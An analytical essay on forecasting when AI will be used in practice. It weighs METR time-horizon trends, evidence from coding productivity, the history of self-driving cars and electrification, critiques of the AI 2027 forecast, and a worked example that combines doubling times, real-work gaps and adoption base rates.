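Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that we have no data on time horizons at 95% or 99%. METR's formula can be used to estimate roughly how much longer AI will take to meet a stricter standard. Suppose AI completes a task half the time today, β is 0.6, and the time horizon doubles every four months.

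| Required success rate | Doublings needed | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.3 | 9 months |
| 95% | 4.9 | 20 months |
| 99% | 7.7 | 31 months |
| 99.9% | 11.5 | 46 months |

The last rows are speculative, since a few hundred test tasks can't measure a failure rate of one in a thousand. The wait will be longer if the remaining failures come from unusual situations that have little to do with task length.

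For many jobs, though, a 50% success rate is enough to be useful. Suppose a task takes a programmer three hours and an agent succeeds 46% of the time. If checking the result takes 20 minutes and the programmer redoes the failures, the average time is just under two hours. The agent saves time as long as checking takes less than 46% of three hours, or 83 minutes. Practical use can therefore begin early where mistakes do little harm and are easy to find.

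OpenAI's researchers find the agents useful. In October the median researcher used agent work worth $2,400 a day at list prices. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. OpenAI has a commercial interest in such results and doesn't pay list prices, but its researchers probably wouldn't use the agents this much if they didn't help.

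### More code, but not as many results

Faster work on one task doesn't always produce more finished products. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, according to an MIT Sloan article from September 2026. Software releases rose by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads. By Amdahl's law, a 180% increase in coding speed would produce 30% more releases if coding made up about 36% of the work. The download figures suggest that users' attention didn't grow with the supply of programs, although downloads are a poor measure of value for specialised software.

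Writing code faster can also create more work later. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), by Hao He and colleagues, compares open-source projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor with similar projects that didn't. The adopters produced code much faster at first, but the gain soon faded. Their code also became more complex and triggered more warnings from automatic checks, and these problems lasted. The researchers identify them as a major cause of the later slowdown.

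People can misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. Today's tools are much better than the ones in that trial, but the result is still a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

When AI agents write scientific software, checking their work can become the main job. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight projects in which agents updated or rewrote research programs. One combined 15 quality-control tools into a single program and cut a run from over 15 hours to 15 minutes. But the agents couldn't reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct. In another project, a rewritten program for locating pieces of genetic code matched the original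 in 99.815% of cases on one test. At that rate, 100 million pieces would produce 185,000 differences, and a biologist would have to decide whether they matter.

The effect on company profits is also slow to appear. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37%. The benefits may still have grown at companies that already reported an effect.

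### Self-driving cars

Driving is a well-documented case of a long wait between a good test result and practical use. By 2010, Google's cars had driven ten difficult 100-mile routes in California without the person behind the wheel having to take over. Ten years later, in October 2020, Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, opened a driverless ride service to the public in part of the Phoenix area.

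Companies had promised to move faster.

| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| Ford, 2016: cars without steering wheels in a ride service by 2021 | Ford closed its self-driving partner, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| Elon Musk, 2016: a Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla missed the date |
| General Motors, 2017: a driverless taxi service in large cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022 |
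| Musk, 2019: more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla launched a small service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car |

The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* cites a review of 31 predictions about self-driving cars that industry insiders had made since 1960. All 27 whose outcome was known were wrong. This record is biased towards predictions with early dates, because one for 2035 could not have failed by 2023.

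Much of the work after 2010 went into handling rare situations, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand or a mattress falling off a lorry. In a city with several junctions per kilometre, a car that handles 99.9% of them correctly would still make a mistake every few hundred kilometres. The early tests couldn't measure the reliability a car needs when nobody is there to take over.

Proving that a self-driving car is safe also takes time. If fatal accidents happen at a rate of R per mile, the chance of none in n miles is about e^(−Rn). To be 95% confident that the rate is below R, a company needs that chance to be 5% or less, so it must drive about 3/R miles without a death. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this to American roads in RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers there had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a company would need 275 million miles without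 a death to show that its cars were at least as safe. That would take 100 cars about twelve and a half years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

Less serious accidents are more frequent, so companies can collect useful evidence about them sooner. A larger fleet also helps, since 2,500 cars could cover the same distance in six months. But regulators and the public want evidence before they accept a large fleet. Regulators can also withdraw their approval, as California did in October 2023 after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service the following year.

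Once Waymo's service worked, it grew quickly. Paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to about 400,000 in February 2026, doubling every seven months. Waymo was aiming for a million a week by the end of 2026, which it would just reach at the same pace. But it still operated only in selected areas of certain cities, and 400,000 rides a week was about 0.14% of Uber's worldwide total. It would have been badly wrong to predict in 2010 that driverless taxis would be everywhere by 2015, and also wrong to predict in 2023 that the slow pace would continue.

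### How long did earlier technologies take?

Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share didn't reach about half until around 1920. The economic historian Paul David explained why electricity took so long to raise productivity in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990).

Steam-powered factories used long shafts and belts to carry power from one large engine to all the machines. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then place machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the others, and use lighter, single-storey buildings. But these changes often required a new factory, and it made little sense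 to abandon an old one that still worked.

A company that adds an AI model to each step of its existing paperwork may resemble those early owners. It saves some time at each step, but it would save more by redesigning the process to remove some steps. The redesign takes longer, although changing software and job descriptions is usually easier than putting up a new building.

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries. They found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, but that the lag was shorter for newer technologies. This supports the acceleration view, since it suggests that the lag for AI should be shorter than the historical average.

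However, their lag ends when a country starts using a technology, not when most people there use it. The Gradient cites later work by Comin and Martí Mestieri, who found that differences in how intensively countries used new technologies explained much of the variation in incomes in the twentieth century. Among recent inventions, the data also favour those that spread quickly. A technology from the 1980s with a 45-year lag wouldn't have reached most countries by 2003, when the data end, so it would probably not be in the study.

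### Individuals and companies

ChatGPT shows how fast adoption can be when people don't need to change much. OpenAI released it in November 2022. It had 100 million weekly users a year later and 800 million by October 2025. People could open a website and start typing, using computers and internet connections they already had.

American companies have moved more slowly. The Census Bureau found that fewer than 4% were using AI to produce goods or services in autumn 2023, and about 10% two years later. The share answering yes to a broader question about AI use rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures discussed by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in August 2026. If this rise is the start of an S-curve and its initial growth rate holds, half of companies will be using AI in a little over three years.

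The two sets of figures measure different things. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe once a week counts as a user, and so does someone who uses it all day. A company may count as a non-user even if its employees use ChatGPT without telling anyone. But companies also face delays that individuals don't, because they have to connect AI to their records, protect customers' data and decide who is responsible when it makes a mistake.

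### Is AI a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think these delays will continue. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing better methods, developing useful products, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Fast progress in methods doesn't make the later stages equally fast, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

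One of their examples is Epic's program that warns hospitals when patients may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but outside researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases at a hospital that used it and produced many false alarms. They also cite a 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, though it assisted with at most 3.5% of working hours.

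Newsroom America reports that Kapoor welcomed METR's addition of more open-ended tasks in November 2026 and wasn't surprised that models did poorly on them. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, says that people who share the normal-technology view prefer market indicators. He used Naam's chart to answer a critic who had extrapolated from METR's time horizons and the ECI to predict that advanced AI would arrive very early.

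The strongest version of the normal-technology view doesn't require AI to stop improving. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a research project with a fixed budget that consists of many necessary tasks. Compared with research done entirely by people, his main formula can be written as

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − γ) + γ · C^(−a))^(1/a)

Here γ is the share of tasks that AI does, and C is how many times more work AI does per dollar than people do on those tasks. The strength of the bottlenecks is a, which ranges from 0 to 1. When a is 1, the formula becomes Amdahl's law. When a is lower, a project can partly make up for slow tasks by doing more of the fast ones.

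| Share of tasks AI does | AI's advantage per dollar | Speed-up, strong bottlenecks (a = 1) | Speed-up, weaker bottlenecks (a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 times | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1,000 times | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| 90% | 1,000 times | 9.9 | 61 |

When bottlenecks are strong, making AI 100 times better at the half of research tasks it already does barely speeds up the research. Raising the share of tasks it does from 50% to 90% speeds it up much more. A rising score on tasks that AI already does well is therefore weak evidence that research will soon speed up, while success at a new type of task can be strong evidence.

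In the model, making AI and other research machines slightly more productive speeds up research by the percentage improvement times the machines' share of research spending. Forecasters can measure that share. If it is 20%, making the machines 10% more productive speeds up research by about 2%.

OpenAI's account of its own models suggests the share of tasks is growing. According to Infobae, researchers said people had come up with all the main ideas in the early training of GPT-6 Astra. They said they developed some ideas for the later GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Researchers who worked on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

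The main reply to the normal-technology view is that AI able to do whole jobs could itself remove many of the delays. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted AI that companies could employ like a remote worker. It would join meetings, use ordinary software and learn the job from colleagues, so companies wouldn't have to redesign their work around it. He expected it to arrive before companies had finished adopting weaker systems, which could make the economic effect sudden.

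This reply is persuasive for delays caused by a shortage of skilled work. An AI that can install software, move records, train staff and write safety documents could shorten many projects that now take companies years. But current models aren't close to managing a whole job reliably. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes experiments in which AI managers run a real café and a shop, including staff, suppliers and government paperwork. It says models still struggle with complex real-world tasks and considers the difference between tidy and messy work one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting general AI.

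Self-driving cars also show the limits of the argument. A driverless taxi replaces a whole worker, uses the same roads and requires almost nothing new from passengers, yet proving it safe still took years. The Gradient describes the opposite case, in which London Underground trains still have drivers even though technology that could at least partly replace them has existed for decades. More capable AI wouldn't by itself change who has the right to decide whether to replace them.

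Suppose the hospital from earlier sections wants to be 95% confident that its translation program makes a dangerous mistake in fewer than one in 10,000 discharge instructions. By the same calculation as for fatal accidents, it needs about 30,000 instructions in a row without such a mistake. If it discharges 50 patients a day, that takes 600 days, however quickly AI wrote the program. Twenty such hospitals sharing their results could finish in 30 days, but they would first have to agree to use the same version and check it the same way.

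## How should trends and base rates be combined in an AI forecast?

Since 2025, AI forecasters have published enough predictions with dates to show how such predictions go wrong. Some extrapolated a trend too aggressively, others were too cautious, and one group moved its dates by years in both directions.

### How AI 2027 got its date

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called *AI 2027*. In it, AI takes over coding in early 2027 and becomes far more capable than people within about a year. The date for the first milestone, a "superhuman coder", came from Lifland and Jurkovic's model, the one with the 10% rule. The simpler version of that model had four steps.

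1. Start from the 80% time horizon of early 2025, which was 15 minutes.
2. Extend the trend until it reaches the time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic thought this was 1.5 months of human work, and Lifland thought it was 10 years.
3. Add some months for the AI to become fast and cheap.
4. Shorten the total, because AI will speed up research along the way.

A computer repeated this many times with slightly different inputs to produce a range of dates. The table shows the effect of the second step alone, assuming that the first doubling takes 4.5 months and that a month has 167 working hours.

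| Time horizon needed | Doublings | Steady doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

Lifland's requirement is 80 times Jurkovic's. That difference moves the date by 28 months on a steady exponential, but by less than eight months under the 10% rule. The date seems to depend little on the job's requirements under that rule only because the curve reaches infinity at 45 months.

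titotal showed how little the data supported this particular curve. He fitted two curves to METR's measurements, each with three adjustable numbers, and they matched the data about equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, when the other had reached only a few months. He then drew six curves that someone could plausibly defend, and they put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

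He also ran the fourth step backwards. The formula implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. The forecasters preferred a more complicated version of the model, which began with the date when AI would match the best human score on a test of research engineering. They had published a curve fitted to past scores on that test, but titotal found that the code didn't use it. Each forecaster had entered a range of dates instead.

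### The forecasters' reply

The forecasters traced the problem with the fourth step to a mistake in their code. Lifland expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrived. Halfway there, the program used 3.06 instead of the 1.87 he had intended. The forecasters corrected this and other problems that titotal and another critic had found, along with a few they found themselves. These corrections moved the median date in the simpler model from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

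They kept the superexponential curve and said they should have given it more than 45%. METR defines task length by how long people take, so an AI that is better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If a finite amount of research can produce such an AI, growth in the time horizon must become superexponential at some point. This is a good argument that the change will happen, but it doesn't establish whether it will happen at a time horizon of one day or ten years.

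They also answered the example in which the AI starts at 15 nanoseconds. If doublings get easier as AI improves, they argued, a much weaker AI should also have a much longer doubling time, so anyone who changes one number should also change the other. This is a fair defence of the general idea, but it doesn't justify the 10% figure.

Other critics used Amdahl's law against the later part of the scenario. The forecasters had estimated that people without AI tools or more computing power would need over a century to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. The scenario shortens this to about a year by assuming that AI speeds up research, eventually by a factor of 2,000. But if even 1% of the work stayed at human speed, the overall speed-up could never exceed a factor of 100.

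Defenders of the scenario replied that its "superhuman AI researcher" is better than the best human researcher at the whole job, so no part of the job stays at human speed, though experiments and computing power could still cause delays. This reply works, but it makes the milestone much harder to reach. Under this definition, any task that AI is slow to learn delays the superhuman researcher's arrival, so a forecaster has to include that delay in the estimated arrival date.

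### Grading the scenario

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the original model in December and put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the original had. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the forecasts earlier again, with Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" going from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

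In August, the group compared events with its scenario and estimated that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75% of that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. At 60%, Kokotajlo said, it would arrive in early 2028. The scenario was roughly right that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind. But the Chinese government hadn't merged the country's AI projects, and the public paid less attention to AI than the scenario predicted.

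The forecasters graded their own predictions and left some older ones out of the comparison. More importantly, most of the acceleration in the story comes later. Even if real progress has kept to 75% of the story's early pace, that doesn't show that the later acceleration will happen.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) also used time horizons, AI companies' revenue, and how much AI speeds up programmers to forecast when the automated coder would arrive. The programmer speedup method assumes that if AI makes programmers u times as fast, u − 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo thought that u was 2, that u − 1 doubled every 5 months, and that an automated coder would mean a u of 20. On those estimates, u − 1 would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a forecast of May 2028.

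The result depends heavily on the starting value of u. A METR study measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. If u started at 1.2, the same calculation gives 33 months instead of 21.

The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and the AI Futures Project acknowledged that its forecasters might have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed what they already believed.

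### The forecast for 2027

That confidence lasted less than three months, until *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responded to METR's study of Anthropic on 10 November 2026. METR estimated that AI caused about 80% of the company's acceleration, which implies that AI was multiplying the company's pace by about 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of the August model had given less than a 4% chance of this by November.

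All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Roughly, this means a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, had previously given a 50% chance of this happening by the end of 2028. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

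| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| August model, keeping only the runs that match a factor of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report | mid-2028 |

These methods again agree fairly well, but they all rely on Anthropic, either through METR's study or through the company's own figures. If AI accounted for only 40% of the acceleration, its multiplier would be 1.25 instead of 1.7. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly because of the urgency and that their modelling may contain errors. When they also required the August model to match a multiplier of 1.2 in May, it forecast a later date.

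The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, although the same post calls for a pause. It is therefore an estimate of how soon this could happen, and a forecast that allowed for pauses and regulation would give a later date.

Such estimates can be unstable. Lifland's median for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything was 2033 in July 2025 and 2035 in January 2026. By November 2026, he gave it at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028. He was right to revise his forecast after surprising evidence, but the size of the change suggests that his earlier range was too narrow, or that he has since put too much weight on one study.

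### Forecasts that were too slow, and one that was too fast

Cotra's January forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 assumed growth too close to the long-run average. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months from its February figure of 12 hours, it will reach about 82 hours in December. In March she raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

By contrast, an expectation of unusually fast progress in 2025 proved too high. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, describes reasonably compelling arguments that more reinforcement learning would raise the time horizon to eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached about three hours. Progress was somewhat faster than before but didn't jump. A plausible cause of acceleration wasn't enough to justify forecasting faster progress than the trend implied, although models did pass eight hours about six months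 later.

Cotra also made forecasts about ten specific tasks, which are a better test of a practical milestone than a time horizon is. For each of five kinds of work, she chose one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of 2026 and a harder one with about a 20% chance. She graded the forecasts in August in *hurtling through 2026* (2026).

| Work | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
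|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Hardest olympiad problem: done | Publishable research paper: arguably done |
| Playing games | *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old: done | *Slay the Spire 2* like a top player after 50 hours: not done |
| Making games | Simple two-hour visual novel: probably done | High-quality ten-hour game: not done |
| Video | Coherent four-minute film: close | Festival-quality film of over ten minutes: not done |
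| Organising | Child's birthday party: unclear | Wedding with 100 guests: far from done |

She estimates that AI reached these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected, but mathematics accounts for much of the surprise. AI was no further ahead than she had predicted at organising a wedding, which takes months of dealing with caterers, guests and a budget. A forecaster who assumed that AI would beat expectations by as much in every kind of work as it did in mathematics would have expected too much. She notes that she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which also tends to make them easier for AI.

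Surveys give much later dates for general AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the median expert predicted 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on other questions) predicted 2047, assuming general AI arrives this century. We can't yet say these dates are wrong, but the institute says recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

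On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system moved from around 2031 at the end of 2024 to October 2032 in July 2026, while test scores rose. These dates are hard to compare with the institute's because the definitions differ. The institute's experts were forecasting AI that beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Metaculus question also requires a system that can assemble a detailed model car, and better mathematics scores are very weak evidence of when a robot will be able to do that.

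### A procedure

The following procedure is designed to avoid these mistakes.

1. **Define the milestone so that people who disagree about AI would agree on whether it has happened.** Include who uses the AI, for what, how often, and how many failures are acceptable.
2. **Split the path to it into stages.** A capability, its performance on real work and its adoption can move at different speeds.
3. **Choose a trend or a base rate for each stage.** A trend suits a quantity that people have measured repeatedly on one scale. A base rate suits steps that depend on organisations, money or permission.
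4. **Test each rule on past data.** Pick an earlier date, use only what people knew then, and compare the forecast with what happened.
5. **Combine ranges, and leave room for what the model omits.** Halstead cut his model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60% for this reason.
6. **Write down what observation would change the forecast.** Otherwise it is easy to explain away a bad result.

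The order matters because Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed by a factor of 80 about what a superhuman coder would need, so they couldn't check how well the trend predicted one.

### A month-long software project

Suppose we want to know when companies will routinely use AI for software projects that would take an engineer a month, or 167 working hours. We count the milestone as reached when half of large software companies give AI such projects every month and accept at least 80% of the results without major repairs.

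The first stage extrapolates the test trend. Suppose the best models' 80% time horizon on tests is 4 hours today. Reaching 167 hours then takes log2(167/4), or 5.4, doublings. That is 19 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months, as in METR's November update, or 38 months at the older doubling time of 7 months.

We can test these rates against past data. By spring 2025, METR had reported doubling times of 7 months since 2019 and 3.5 months since 2024, and *AI 2027* had used 4.5 months with the 10% rule. The table applies all three to the 50% time horizon, starting from 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024.

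| Rule | Forecast for February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | under 3 hours |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 11 hours |
| First doubling 4.5 months, then 10% shorter each time | 8 hours |
| METR's measurement | 12 hours (5 to 66) |

The seven-month rule fails this test, while the other two fall within METR's interval. The test supports using the recent pace but gives no reason to prefer the superexponential curve. The forecast below uses doubling times of 2, 3.6 and 7 months. Two months is roughly the doubling time we would see if the whole industry sped up as much as Anthropic may have.

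Splitting the project into smaller parts shortens the first stage only if a person or another AI finds and fixes the mistakes between one part and the next. Cotra points out that people divide most month-long projects into parts anyway. Four parts of about 42 hours each would require two fewer doublings. But if AI completes each part 80% of the time, it completes all four only 41% of the time. To succeed 80% of the time overall, it needs to succeed about 95% of the time on each part, which requires about two and a half more doublings by METR's formula (with β at 0.6).

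The second stage accounts for the gap between tests and real work. If performance on real work grows as fast as on tests, Naam's factor of 33 for OpenAI brings the total to 10.4 doublings, or 38 months at the current pace. Since METR's human completion times may explain part of the gap, the forecast uses factors of 3.3, 10 and 33.

If performance on real work doesn't grow as fast as performance on tests, the test trend can't tell us when AI will reach a practical milestone. OpenAI's figures imply a doubling time of 19 months, though this estimate is very uncertain. At that rate, 10.4 doublings would take more than 16 years.

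Forecasting the last stage, adoption, requires a base rate. A software company that already uses coding agents might need only 6 months to trust them with longer projects. One that plans a 12-month change would take about 21 months if it overran by 73%, the average cost overrun for information technology projects. For a slow case, McKinsey found that the share of large companies expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year. An S-curve growing at that rate takes about 45 months to go from 10% to 50%.

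### From three ranges to one forecast

Three doubling times, three gaps and three adoption times make 27 combinations. If we treat them as equally likely, the median wait from December 2026 is 59 months, which puts the milestone in late 2031. In 21 of the 27 combinations, the milestone arrives between mid-2029 and late 2034.

These figures still assume that AI improves as quickly at real work as it does on tests. Suppose there is a 30% chance that it doesn't, and that the milestone is then more than ten years away. The 30% is a judgment that takes into account both the slow growth at 80% success in OpenAI's figures and the much faster growth at 50%.

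| Milestone reached within | If real work keeps pace with tests | With a 30% chance that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 19% | 13% |
| 5 years | 52% | 36% |
| 8 years | 93% | 65% |

Including that possibility moves the median from late 2031 to spring 2033. It affects the later dates more. The chance that the milestone takes more than eight years rises from 7% to 35%.

To see which assumption matters most, we can change one at a time and keep the others at their middle values. The wait is 52 months when all are at their middle values.

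| Assumption | Values tried | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Test time horizon today | 9 or 4 hours | 48 or 52 months |
| Gap between tests and real work | 3.3 or 33 times | 47 or 59 months |
| Adoption | 6 or 45 months | 37 or 76 months |
| Doubling time | 2 or 7 months | 38 or 82 months |
| Doubling time on real work only | 3.6 or 19 months | 52 or 186 months |

Whether AI improves as fast on real work as on tests affects the forecast far more than any other factor. The size of today's gap between the two matters much less, because even a factor of 33 is only about five doublings. Adoption matters almost as much as the doubling time on tests, although forecasters have spent far more effort on the doubling time.

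The 27 combinations also treat the three assumptions as independent, which they probably aren't. Very capable AI could help companies install AI systems, so fast progress and fast adoption may go together. That would make both very early and very late dates more likely.

If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, the first two stages could be over by the end of that year. Adoption would still take 6 to 45 months on these assumptions, so the milestone would arrive between mid-2028 and autumn 2031. Anyone who expects faster adoption needs to explain how AI would speed it up.

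### What would change the forecast

The most useful new evidence would be another year of OpenAI's figures on real research tasks. METR's formula implies that the agents' success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks would rise from 35% in October 2026 to about 71% a year later if the time horizon on this work doubles every 3.6 months, but to only about 42% if it doubles every 19 months.

If the result is near 71%, the chance of slow growth should fall from 30% to perhaps 10%, provided that researchers haven't switched to giving agents easier tasks. That would move the median from spring 2033 to about mid-2032. If the result is near 42%, the chance of slow growth should rise well above 30%, even if AI has by then passed every test METR can build.
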